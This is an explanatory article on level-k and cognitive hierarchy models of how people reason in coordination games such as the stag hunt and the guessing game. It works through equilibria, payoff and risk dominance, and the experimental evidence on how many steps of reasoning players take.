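# Level-k models of strategic reasoning and how well they fit human play in coordination games

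## What is a coordination game, and why is it hard to predict?

A coordination game is a situation with two or more stable outcomes in which people do well only if their choices fit together. Examples include drivers who must all keep to the same side of the road, depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a shaky bank, and two friends who have lost each other in a city. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Game theorists can list the stable outcomes of a coordination game exactly, but they often cannot predict which one people will reach. Level-k models are one attempt to make that prediction. In these models, a player imagines how a naive person would act, works out the best reply, then the best reply to that reply, and so on for a few steps.

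### A stag hunt in numbers

The best-known coordination game takes its name from a passage in Rousseau, which van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, restate in formal terms. Each member of a group of hunters decides alone whether to help the others hunt a stag or to go off after hares. Hares need no help. The stag hunt is likely to fail unless the others join in. For two players, with suitable numbers, the game looks like this:

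| | Column chooses A (stag) | Column chooses B (hare) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses A (stag)** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **Row chooses B (hare)** | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

In this payoff table, the Row player picks a row and the Column player picks a column, without knowing each other's choice. Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second. If both choose A, each gets 10. A player who chooses A alone gets 0, and a player who chooses B gets 7 whatever the other player does.

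A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what she believes the other will do. If Row is sure that Column will choose A, her best response is A, which gives her 10 rather than 7. If she is sure that Column will choose B, her best response is B, which gives her 7 rather than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by switching alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, one where both choose A and one where both choose B. If one player chooses A and the other chooses B, the player who chose A gets 0 and would have got 7 by choosing B.

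Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, recommend reading this definition as an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which each player acts sensibly on her beliefs about the other and those beliefs are correct. The second condition is the hard one when two strangers play a game for the first time.

Usually Row is not sure of anything. Suppose she thinks Column will choose A with probability *p*. Write *a* for the payoff of A when the partner matches it, *b* for the payoff of A when the partner does not, and *c* for the safe payoff of B. Then A is the better choice when

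*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b* > *c*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *p\** = (*c* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*) = (7 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.7.

The threshold *p\** is the probability of a partner taking the risky option above which a player does better by taking it too. Here Row needs to be more than 70% confident that her partner will choose A. At exactly 70% she is indifferent, which gives the game a third equilibrium, in which both players choose A with probability 0.7. The general formula in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) also covers games in which B's payoff depends on the partner's choice, and it also gives 0.7 here. Experimenters often report 1 − *p\**, called the "basin of attraction" of the risky option. This is the highest probability of the partner choosing B at which A is still worth choosing, here 0.3.

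### Three simpler relatives

In a stag hunt, a player always has the safe option of hunting hares. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) studies games without a safe option, in which players who fail to match each other's choices get nothing.

In a **pure coordination game** every match pays everyone the same, and the options differ only in their names.

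| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

In a **Hi-Lo game** one match is better than the other for both players.

| | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Lo** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

In **Battle of the Sexes** both players want to match but disagree about where.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

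People almost always choose Hi in Hi-Lo games with just two options, as Faillo and colleagues note, but best-response reasoning alone does not predict this. Each player's best response is to match whatever the other chooses, so both choosing Hi and both choosing Lo are Nash equilibria. A theorist therefore needs some further principle to predict Hi.

### Why rationality leaves the choice open

Even very clever players may not be able to reason their way to the same choice. Suppose Row is rational, knows that Column is rational, knows that Column knows she is rational, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality. In the stag hunt, Row can justify A because she expects Column to choose A, because Column expects A from her, because Column thinks she expects A from Column, and so on. She can justify B in the same way. Crawford and colleagues call such a chain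 of beliefs a "helix". They point out that every option in a coordination game is a best response to some belief, so common knowledge of rationality need not rule out any of them. Row could even choose A while Column chooses B, without either making an error of logic.

Assuming equilibrium leaves three possibilities: both players choose A, both choose B, or both randomise, in which case they may still choose differently. Theorists have proposed many stricter definitions of equilibrium, called refinements, to shorten such lists. None of the established refinements rules out either the A or the B equilibrium because, as van Damme and Carlsson show, both are strict, meaning that a player who departs from either one alone is worse off.

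In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory meant to select one equilibrium in every game. Two of its criteria are now standard. The *payoff-dominant* equilibrium is the one that every player prefers to the others. In the running example it is A, which pays 10 rather than 7. The *risk-dominant* equilibrium, in a symmetric game with two players and two options, is the one reached by best-responding to a partner who is equally likely to pick either option. Against such a partner A earns 5 on average and B earns 7, so B is risk-dominant. Comparing what players lose by switching alone gives the same result. A player loses 3 by switching from the A outcome and 7 by switching from the B outcome. The products of the two players' losses are 9 for A and 49 for B, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

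The two criteria therefore disagree about the running example, though they would agree on A if the hare were worth less than 5. In Hi-Lo, both select Hi. Neither helps in pure coordination games, where the coordinated outcomes have identical payoffs. In Battle of the Sexes, the players rank the coordinated outcomes in opposite orders, so payoff dominance can't select one. A player who best-responds to an opponent who chooses by coin toss picks her own favourite, and if both players do this, they fail to coordinate.

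In a stag hunt, Harsanyi and Selten give priority to payoff dominance, though they knew its justification was open to question. One argument for it is that players who could talk would persuade each other to choose A, and since they know this, they can choose A without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the pair reasons as a unit, when the task was to explain what each individual would do. They also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting together is payoff-dominant, but *p\** is 0.9, and they believe many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

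Theorists can derive either answer by adding detail to the game. Carlsson and van Damme gave the players slightly uncertain information about the payoffs, and the risk-dominant outcome followed in two-player, two-option games. Kuhle instead lets hunters glimpse each other's equipment and revise their plans. Play then ends almost surely in the payoff-dominant outcome, even where the safe outcome is risk-dominant, provided that the glimpses are accurate, hunters lose little by revising, and they occasionally make mistakes. Neither result helps much in predicting what two people will do when they see only the payoff table and can't observe each other.

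Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance reliably predicts what people do in experiments. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects. In two of the games, nobody was choosing the stag by the eighth period, contrary to payoff dominance. Risk dominance did better on average but also failed in particular games. One game is nearly the same as the running example, with a threshold of 0.69. Risk dominance predicts the safe option there, but 73% of subjects chose the stag in the first period and 53% did in the eighth. Across all the games, the share choosing the stag rose with its basin of attraction, so the size of the risk matters even if crossing the halfway mark makes no special difference. A general aversion to risk does not seem to explain the pattern. Some experimenters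 paid their subjects in lottery tickets, a method designed to make people care only about average payoffs, and it made no consistent difference.

### Focal points

While theory leaves the choice open, people facing these games often manage rather well. The first systematic illustrations came from the economist Schelling (1980), whose book originally appeared in 1960. He put a series of puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. Asked to name heads or tails, with a prize if their partner named the same, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. If one draws two of those answers at random they match about 75% of the time, against 50% for coin-tossers. Asked to tick one of sixteen squares in a grid, 24 out of 41 ticked the upper left corner. Respondents who had to meet someone in New York City, with no place agreed, mostly chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and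 nearly all of them would have turned up at noon. (The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain the station.)

Schelling called such solutions focal points, meaning equilibria that players settle on because something makes them stand out to everyone. An equilibrium can stand out because of convention, precedent, position on a page or shared local knowledge, none of which appears in a payoff table. Prominence alone is not always enough, because the option should also be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven respondents who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

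He also tried games in which the players' interests diverge, including the Battle of the Sexes in the table above. Of the 22 people who would have earned more from heads, 16 chose heads. Of the 22 who would have earned more from tails, 15 also chose heads, apparently resigned to the smaller prize. Pairing every player on one side with every player on the other gives a match 58% of the time. This is only modestly better than chance, though Schelling judged that together they did "substantially better than at random". At the stated prizes, the side favoured by heads would average $1.66 and the other side $1.25. Both sides would have averaged $1.25 by tossing coins, so the whole gain from coordinating went to the side favoured by heads. Later experimenters tested the power of labels under stricter conditions and found that conflicts of interest matter a good deal.

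### First play and later play

Schelling's respondents had no chance to see how others had answered and try again. Economists call such choices, made the first time people play a game and before any feedback, initial responses. People who have played a game many times can predict their partners from experience, and Crawford and colleagues report a strong tendency for experienced players to converge on some equilibrium. Level-k models describe how people think in a new game, when they have only their own reasoning to go on.

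To observe initial responses, experimenters have to withhold feedback. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2026) had 606 students play seven stag hunts, with a randomly drawn partner in each, and gave them no results between games. Two players who both hunted stag earned 70 points each, while hunting hare earned between 20 and 60 points depending on the game, so the threshold ranged from one sixth to five sixths. A student might have thought more about the seventh choice than the first, but still made it without knowing what earlier partners had done.

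First choices matter even if we care only about where a group ends up, because they can determine which equilibrium it reaches. Suppose a large population plays the running example repeatedly, with everyone best-responding to the previous round. If 75% choose A in the first round, A is worth 7.5 on average, more than the hare, so the rest switch to A. If 65% choose A, it is worth only 6.5, less than the hare, so the population switches to B.

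In experiments reported by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, groups of nine people chose an "effort" from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, and learned the group's median after each. Players earned most by matching the median, and high medians paid better than low ones. In the main version, each player would have earned $1.30 per round if the group settled on 7 and $1.00 if it settled on 4. Only 15% of subjects opened with 7. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, reviewed the results and found that every group converged to the equilibrium at its first-round median, and that all six groups in the main version ended below 7. Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, likewise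 found that small differences in starting conditions could lead groups to different equilibria, and that some groups failed to coordinate well because of what they called "small historical accidents".

The opening round does not always determine where play ends up. In a related experiment from 1990, groups of 14 to 16 people earned payoffs that depended on the lowest effort in the group instead of the median. Crawford reports that about 31% of subjects opened with 7 and only 2% with 1, yet play in these large groups drifted down towards 1. A single cautious player could lower the minimum, which gave the others good reason to reduce their own effort.

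## How does a level-k player reason?

A level-k player reasons about a new game in a few steps, starting from level 0 (L0), a probability distribution over the options representing naive play. In most applications L0 picks every option with equal probability, though some researchers let it favour options that stand out. A level-1 (L1) player believes that everyone else plays like L0 and chooses a best response. A level-2 (L2) player believes that everyone else is an L1 player and best-responds to that. In general, an L*k* player best-responds to the belief that all the others are at level *k* − 1.

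To predict what a whole group will do, a researcher also needs to know how many people reason at each level and how often they slip. Write *f*(*k*) for the share of people at level *k*. For the slips, most researchers use a "logit" error term, which makes the probability that a player chooses option *x* proportional to

exp(*λ* · expected payoff of *x*).

The expected payoff follows from the beliefs that go with her level. The precision *λ* measures how closely she keeps to her best response. At *λ* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *λ* grows her mistakes disappear. If *P*ₖ(*x*) is the resulting probability that a level-*k* player chooses *x*, the predicted share of the group choosing *x* is

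*f*(0)·*P*₀(*x*) + *f*(1)·*P*₁(*x*) + *f*(2)·*P*₂(*x*) + …

Researchers estimate the shares and the precision from their data, or take them from earlier experiments. Crawford and colleagues report that the estimates usually put most of the weight on L1 and L2, with perhaps some on L3.

In the earlier stag hunt, with its payoffs of 10, 0 and 7, an L1 player imagines a partner who picks at random, so she chooses the risk-dominant option, the hare, which yields 2 more than the stag on average. An L2 player expects her partner to choose the hare, so she chooses it too, as does every higher level. With a precision of 0.5, an L1 player would choose the hare 73% of the time and an L2 player 97% of the time. The L2 player errs less often because, given her beliefs, choosing the stag lowers her expected payoff by 7, compared with 2 for the L1 player.

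The model gives one prediction for a game with several equilibria, except when a player is indifferent between choices. Each player's chain of beliefs ends at L0, so once a researcher has fixed L0, the choice at each higher level follows from the one below. Unlike players in equilibrium, level-k players can be wrong about each other. Indifference arises in the heads-or-tails game if L0 picks each name with equal probability, because an L1 player then has no reason to prefer either. The model's prediction can also be wrong, as it was for most first choices in the nearly identical stag hunt that Dal Bó and colleagues analysed.

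L0 may not describe any real player. It describes how L1 players think other people behave, and how L2 players think L1 players expect others to behave. Crawford and colleagues note that when researchers estimate the share of L0 players separately from the error term, it is almost always very low or zero. L0 still matters in a group without any L0 players, because everyone's reasoning starts from it. L1 and higher players are rational in that, apart from slips, they maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs. Their only systematic mistake is an oversimplified view of other people.

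### The guessing game

A stag hunt is poorly suited to measuring how many steps of reasoning players take, because L1, L2 and L3 players all choose the same action. The classic evidence for levels comes from a game in which each level chooses a different number. Every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins the prize. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because whenever the average is above 0, some player could do better by guessing lower.

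A level-k player gets there only part of the way. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, and two thirds of that is 33.3. If the others reason like this and choose 33.3, the best reply is 22.2, and the reply to that is 14.8. The level-*k* guess is 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches 0 but never reaches it. (The exact best replies are a little lower because a player's own guess moves the average. In a group of 15, L1's would be 32.6.)

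Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) reports classroom sessions of this game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, then about $13. The target was half the average in three sessions (48 subjects), two thirds in four sessions (67 subjects), and four thirds in three sessions (51 subjects). Each group played four rounds and saw all the chosen numbers after each round, so only the first-round choices are initial responses.

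Nobody chose 0 as a first guess in the sessions where 0 was the equilibrium, and only 6% chose a number below 10. The average first guess was 27.1 when the target was half the average and 36.7 when it was two thirds. The guesses also clustered around the predicted steps. Nagel defined a band around each step, such as 30 to 37 for the first and 20 to 25 for the second in the two-thirds game. Across the half and two-thirds sessions, almost 50% of guesses fell in the bands for the first two steps, with few in the gap between them. The clustering was statistically significant at the 5% level or better for all three multipliers. Only 6% to 10% of subjects went to a third step or beyond.

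The same pattern appeared in the newspaper contests that Crawford and colleagues review, in which more than 7,500 volunteers played the game through the *Financial Times* and two other publications. Random error around an equilibrium of 0 would not produce spikes at particular higher numbers or make those spikes move with the multiplier as the level-k formula predicts.

The spikes leave some doubt about how the players reasoned. Suppose a player notices that the target can never exceed 66.7, rules out all higher guesses, and treats the remaining numbers as equally likely. She then expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, like an L2 player. Game theorists call this reasoning iterated dominance because it removes options that are never better than some alternative. When the target is four thirds of the average, no guesses can be removed this way, yet guesses still bunched around the steps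 from 50. This favours the level-k account, but one guess from each person is weak evidence of how that person thinks.

Guesses fell towards 0 in later rounds even though most players reasoned about as far as before, because they had updated their starting point. Nagel measured each guess against the previous round's average and found that the most common depth stayed at two steps. In the two-thirds sessions, 31% of guesses were at that depth in the second round, 46% in the third and 48% in the fourth.

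Nagel proposed finite steps of reasoning in a 1993 discussion paper, *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing*. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed a similar model through different experiments, described in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994). They gave each subject a series of symmetric two-player games with three options each and no feedback between games. According to the review by Crawford and colleagues, they could assign 35 of 40 subjects to a single rule with at least 90% probability. They classed 18 as L2, 8 as L1 and 9 as equilibrium players who make errors.

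Their follow-up, *On Players’ Models of Other Players* (1995), shows how much such counts depend on the list of rules a researcher starts with. Stahl and Wilson added a "Worldly" type, who best-responds to an estimated mixture of L1 and equilibrium players. This time they classed 17 of 40 new subjects as Worldly and only one as L2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the Worldly rule overfits, because its definition uses numbers estimated from the same subjects' choices. Even if it doesn't, a flexible rule can often match choices by luck when a game has three options.

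### Allowing for several kinds of opponent

It's a little odd that an L2 player thinks everyone else is L1, since someone who can imagine one kind of less sophisticated player can presumably imagine two. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) instead assume that each player believes the others are a mixture of all the levels below her own.

The model needs to specify the mixture. Camerer and colleagues assume that the levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution,

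*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−*τ*) · *τ*^*k* / *k*!,

where *τ* is the average number of steps. The ratio of each level's share to that of the level below is *τ*/*k*, so each further step becomes relatively rarer. The authors justify this by the strain that each step puts on working memory. A level-*k* player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her but overlooks everyone at her own level or above. Her belief about the share of players at a lower level *h* is therefore

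*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)].

When the mean level is 1.5, 22.3% of the population is L0 and 33.5% is L1. An L2 player assumes everyone else is L0 or L1, so she scales those shares up to total 100%, which gives 40% L0 and 60% L1. In the two-thirds game, she expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

| Level | Share of population when *τ* = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
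|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| L1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| L2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| L3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The L1 player is the same in both models. Above that level, cognitive hierarchy players move down more slowly because they keep allowing for naive opponents. If the Poisson assumption is right, their beliefs also become more accurate at higher levels, whereas a high-level player in the level-k model thinks everybody else is just one step behind. In the stag hunt the difference doesn't matter. An L2 player in the cognitive hierarchy thinks her partner will hunt stag with probability 0.2, far below the 0.7 she would need. She and all higher-level players choose the hare, and the only stag hunters are half of the L0 players, about 11% of the population.

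Unlike level-k, the cognitive hierarchy model requires some players to be L0, because a Poisson distribution can't give them a share of zero. These players also serve as the model's error term, since higher-level players normally make no mistakes. Crawford and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer level-k, because estimates that separate L0 from error find few or no L0 players. Camerer and colleagues report that a version in which players consider only the level just below them fitted their data about as well as the cognitive hierarchy model did. The fit got worse when they let players recognise others at their own level.

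They support the model by showing that it can describe play in many games with a single number, *τ*. Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, the best-fitting *τ* averaged 1.6, with a median of 1.3. In 60 other games, mostly small payoff tables, the median was 1.55. They proposed 1.5 as a working value for new games, though individual estimates ranged from 0 to 4.9 in the guessing games alone. The model failed badly in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many people chose the equilibrium option even though no number of steps from a random L0 leads to it.

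### Models built on noise

Level-k models treat most departures from equilibrium as the result of mistaken but orderly beliefs. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, does almost the reverse. Players' beliefs are correct on average, but everyone makes errors, makes costly errors less often, and takes other people's errors into account. In the stag hunt, with logit errors, the probability *p* of choosing the stag must satisfy

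*p* = 1 / [1 + exp(−*λ*(10*p* − 7))].

The *p* on the right is the probability players assign to their partner hunting stag, and the *p* on the left is the probability that they hunt stag themselves. At a precision of 0.5 the only solution is about 0.035, so nearly everyone hunts hare. At a precision of 2 there are three solutions, two of them close to the all-stag and all-hare equilibria, so the original problem of choosing between those equilibria returns.

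Quantal response equilibrium often fits first choices better than equilibrium with simple errors added. Crawford and colleagues think it is unlikely to describe how anyone thinks, because finding a distribution of choices that reproduces itself is even harder than finding an ordinary equilibrium. Their other main objection is that the model's predictions depend heavily on the assumed shape of the errors. A researcher who is free to choose any shape can fit any dataset that has one choice per player per game. More restrictive versions do rule out some datasets, but Crawford and colleagues argue that no reasonable error distribution would reproduce the separate spikes in the guessing game.

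Goeree and Holt (2004), in *A Model of Noisy Introspection*, kept the noise but dropped the requirement that beliefs be correct. Their model is meant for games people play only once. A player thinks about what the other will do, what the other thinks she will do, and so on, as in a level-k model. But she allows for noise in the other's response at each step, and the noise grows with each layer until the most distant beliefs are uniformly random. She doesn't have to find a fixed point, but she has to track more layers of uncertain belief than a level-k player does.

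One comparison clearly favoured models with noise over level-k. In the 11–20 game, each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. The natural starting point is 20, and each step of reasoning lowers the request by one. Experimenters had repeatedly found between zero and three steps, which looks like good evidence for level-k. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018) replicated that result in *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*, then fitted four models to the data and used them to predict choices and beliefs in five very similar games. The models in which players know that everyone makes errors, and know that everyone knows it, predicted best, and noisy introspection did remarkably well. A model that describes the steps in one game well may therefore predict worse than another model when the payoffs change.

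### Sixteen games and a record of every search

To identify a person's rule, a researcher needs many choices from the same person, in games where different rules lead to different choices. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) collected such choices in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, where 88 students at the University of California, San Diego, played 16 guessing games, with a new partner each time and no feedback. In each game a player had her own target and limits for her guess, and earned more the closer that guess was to her target multiplied by her partner's guess.

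In one game, your target is 0.7 and your limits are 300 and 500, while your partner's target is 1.5 and her limits are 100 and 900. If you are an L1 player, you expect your partner to guess the midpoint of her range, 500, so you guess 0.7 × 500 = 350. If you are an L2 player, you expect an L1 partner to guess 1.5 times the midpoint of your range, or 1.5 × 400 = 600, so you guess 0.7 × 600 = 420. An L3 player in your position guesses 367.5. Your equilibrium guess is 500, because the two targets multiply to slightly more than 1 and repeated best replies push both players' guesses up until one hits a limit. A player reasoning by iterated dominance would need 22 rounds to find this. The simplest dominance rule gives 420 here, the same as L2, but the two rules differ in 13 of the 16 games.

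Of the 88 students, 43 made the guess that one of the rules prescribes, to within half a point, in at least seven of the 16 games. Twenty of them matched L1, twelve L2, three L3 and eight equilibrium. Two L2 players and one L1 player matched in all 16 games. With hundreds of possible guesses per game, chance could hardly produce this. Since the rules assume that people understand the game and want to earn as much as possible, confusion, spite and fear of risk could also be set aside as explanations for the 35 who matched a level-k rule.

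The other 45 students matched no rule this closely. Costa-Gomes and Crawford used statistical estimates to assign some of them to rules. To look for rules they might have missed, they then treated each student's 16 guesses as a rule and checked whether it described other students better than the standard rules did. If several students had used the same missing rule, they would have formed a cluster. The search found five small clusters, with 11 students in total, and no common rule that had been left out. Finally, they added data on what each student had looked up on the screen to the analysis.

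| Best-fitting rule | Clear from guesses alone | After statistical estimates and test | After adding searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 20 | 27 | 29 |
| L2 | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| L3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Other rules | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| None | 45 | 30 | 33 |

By the strictest count, level-k rules describe half of the students, and no rule describes 33 of them. The researchers concluded that it would be hard to predict the unclassified students' guesses better than by assuming random play. These students were not necessarily guessing blindly, though. Of the 45 students whose rule was not obvious at first, 31 avoided clearly bad guesses at least 80% of the time, compared with 62% for random guesses.

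For 71 of the students, the computer hid the targets and limits in six boxes, which they had to open one at a time, and recorded their searches. An L1 player needs only her own target and her partner's two limits. An L2 player needs all six numbers, because she has to combine her partner's target with her own limits to work out what an L1 partner would guess. Searches can therefore distinguish rules that prescribe the same guess. In these games, a cognitive hierarchy L2 player with a mean of 1.5 makes exactly the same guesses as a level-k L2 player, but Crawford and colleagues report that the searches clearly favour the level-k version.

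Such evidence relies on assumptions about how people look things up. One student made the exact L1 guess in nine games but usually opened the boxes in an order that the study's theory of L1 searches did not allow, so the combined analysis failed to identify the student as an L1 player. Hiding the numbers doesn't seem to have changed behaviour much, since the guesses of the 17 students who saw all six numbers throughout did not differ significantly from the others'.

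In an experiment that Crawford and colleagues describe, Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker had subjects play 14 games with three options per player and also state what they expected their opponents to do. Most people's stated beliefs were close to those of an L2 player, who expects L1 opponents, but most of their choices were close to an L1 player's. If people reasoned exactly as the level-k model describes, they would form beliefs first and then choose based on them. They may instead have chosen by a simple rule and thought harder about their opponents only when asked.

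### Why do people stop after one or two steps?

Someone may guess 22 in the two-thirds game because she ran out of mental energy after two steps of reasoning. She may also make the same guess because she expects the others to guess about 33, even though she sees that the logic leads to zero.

Camerer and colleagues lean towards limited ability as the explanation, combined with people's overconfidence about how their reasoning compares with others'. They cite an experiment in which people with better working memory were somewhat more likely to reason by iterated dominance. Their own estimates of the average number of steps are higher in groups with strong analytical skills. The average was 3.7 for game theorists and 2.8 for portfolio managers, against 1.6 for American high-school students and 1.0 for company chief executives. Higher stakes also seemed to matter, with estimates at least twice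 as high in games worth $4 per person per round as in games worth $1. But only 14 people played for the higher stakes, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The comparison between groups is also ambiguous, because game theorists guessing against other game theorists have good reason to expect low numbers, whatever their own limits.

Crawford and colleagues think that people stop mainly because they don't expect others to go further, though in 2012 they called the evidence "not yet conclusive". Nagel's results fit this view. The best first guess was about 13.5 when the target was half the average and about 25 when it was two thirds. Both are close to the second step, so players who stopped there did well, and anyone who reasoned all the way to 0 would have done worse.

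Costa-Gomes and Crawford tested ability more directly, with 148 further participants who played the same 16 games against a computer. They told each participant which rule the computer followed, taught her to work out its guesses, and paid her for replying well. In the equilibrium version, a large majority could find the equilibrium guesses, but they had first learned three methods for doing so and might never have thought of these unaided. Participants also found level-k guesses much easier than equilibrium guesses, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford accept that this is probably part of the reason level-k rules were so common among the untrained students.

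A sharper test would keep the player and the game the same and change only what she believes about her opponents. If she stops reasoning because of what she expects from them, she should take more steps against people she thinks are cleverer, but not if she has already reached her own limit.

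## Where does the reasoning start, and can the starting point be observed?

The experiment in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* came close to such a test. Undergraduates' choices shifted towards higher levels when they played against graduate students instead of each other. A separate group played against computers that picked every option with equal probability, and their choices shifted towards lower levels. This group knew how the computers chose, so they knew exactly what L0 was. In most games nobody tells the players where to start, so researchers have to assume a starting point or measure it.

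### Why L0 must not be strategic

Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing L0, but an L0 player must be non-strategic, meaning that she does not work out what other people will do in pursuit of their own interests. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, let L0 follow a rule only if it does not depend on beliefs about how others will try to maximise their own payoffs. This permits "Choose the option with the largest payoff in the table", which takes no account of what the other player wants, but rules out "Choose the best reply to what a sensible partner would do". Non-strategic players aren't necessarily thoughtless, since some of the permitted rules take a fair amount of arithmetic.

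Without this restriction the theory becomes circular. Suppose L0 in the stag hunt is someone who does whatever she expects a sensible partner to do. To specify her choice, researchers must first assume what sensible people do in a stag hunt, which is what the model was meant to predict. Every level then hunts whichever animal they assumed, stag or hare. Crawford and colleagues cite Reinhard Selten's remark that the basic concepts of game theory are often circular, whereas people seem to reason by procedures that lead directly to an answer. The theory would also become circular if players could consider opponents at their own level. Each player would then need a best response to people who reason just as she does, and finding one is much like finding an equilibrium.

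Requiring L0 to be non-strategic still allows many versions of L0. For example, a player who hunts stag because 10 is the largest payoff in the table is non-strategic, and if L0 plays this way, every higher level hunts stag too. Researchers therefore need an independent reason for the L0 they choose.

### Random choice and options that stand out

The case for a uniformly random L0 is that an L1 player knows her payoff depends on other people but has not yet considered their incentives, so she treats all their options as equally likely. A uniform L0 also requires no insight into the game, and it prevents researchers from picking whichever starting point fits their data.

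It is not always believable, though. Wright and Leyton-Brown give the example of an option that always yields very low payoffs for everyone. Even a careless player would probably avoid it, and other players would expect her to.

With more than two players, researchers also have to decide what an L1 player treats as uniformly random. In the effort game where payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group, suppose an L1 player faces 14 others who each pick a number from 1 to 7 at random. The chance that at least one of them picks 1 is about 88%. Crawford and colleagues note that researchers sometimes apply the uniform distribution instead to the relevant summary of the others' choices, which in this game is the minimum. The L1 player then expects the minimum to be 4 on average and has much more reason to make an effort.

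Where options have names or positions, L0 can favour the ones that stand out. This removes the indifference in the heads-or-tails game. If L0 picks heads even slightly more often than tails, an L1 player's best response is heads, and so is every higher level's. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri used this kind of L0 for hide-and-seek games, in which one player hides something in one of several labelled places and the other guesses where it is. According to Wright and Leyton-Brown, Crawford and Iriberri marked places as salient because of features such as being leftmost, then estimated from the choices how strongly each feature attracted L0. They assumed that no real player was L0.

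Payoffs can stand out too. In a Battle of the Sexes with labelled options, a naive player might choose the option with the more prominent label or the one that could earn her more. Crawford and colleagues describe a model in which L0 responds to both.

In other games, researchers have assumed that L0 takes one obvious action, such as bidding her true valuation in an auction or spreading her troops evenly over all the battlefields in a game about dividing an army. These are reasonable guesses, but they rest on the researcher's judgement. Some experimenters look for independent evidence by asking people to pick an option when they have no partner to match.

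### Taking messages literally

When players can talk before they choose, L0 also needs a rule for messages. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs. In a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium players ignore cheap talk because a sender would never knowingly tell her opponent anything useful. Yet people do lie to their opponents, who sometimes believe them.

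Crawford and colleagues describe Vincent Crawford's 2003 explanation of deception, in which an L0 sender tells the truth and an L0 receiver believes her. He reasoned that it would be odd for someone to start interpreting a message anywhere but at its literal meaning. An L1 sender lies because she expects the receiver to believe her, and an L1 receiver is fooled because she expects the truth. Crawford also included sophisticated players who know how common each type is, and found that they could sometimes deceive even one another.

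*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2010) extended the idea to games in which players can gain from coordinating. In its model, the L0 player does not understand how choices lead to payoffs. She picks an action at random, announces it truthfully and ignores her partner's announcement. All other players have a slight preference for honesty, which matters only when they have nothing to gain from lying.

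Take the stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 7 and 0. Without talk, every level from L1 up hunts hare. Now let one player, the sender, announce what she intends to do:

- An L1 sender believes that the receiver will ignore her and choose at random. She hunts hare and honestly says so.
- An L1 receiver believes the sender, so she hunts stag if she hears "stag" and hare if she hears "hare".
- An L2 sender expects the receiver to follow her announcement, so she announces the stag and hunts it.
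- An L2 receiver expects to hear "hare". If she hears "stag" instead, she supposes that the sender is a truthful L0 player, and hunts stag.

Higher levels behave like L2. If nobody is actually L0, the two players always coordinate, and they get the stag whenever the sender is L2 or above. The message works by reassuring the receiver that the risky option is safe enough.

If both players send messages at the same time, an L1 player plans to follow whatever she hears. She doesn't yet know what she will do, so she sends a message at random. An L2 player expects her partner to follow her message, so she announces that she will hunt the stag and does so regardless of what she hears. A pair with at least one player at L2 or above therefore gets the stag. Two L1 players each follow the other's random message, so they fail to coordinate when the messages differ, which happens half the time.

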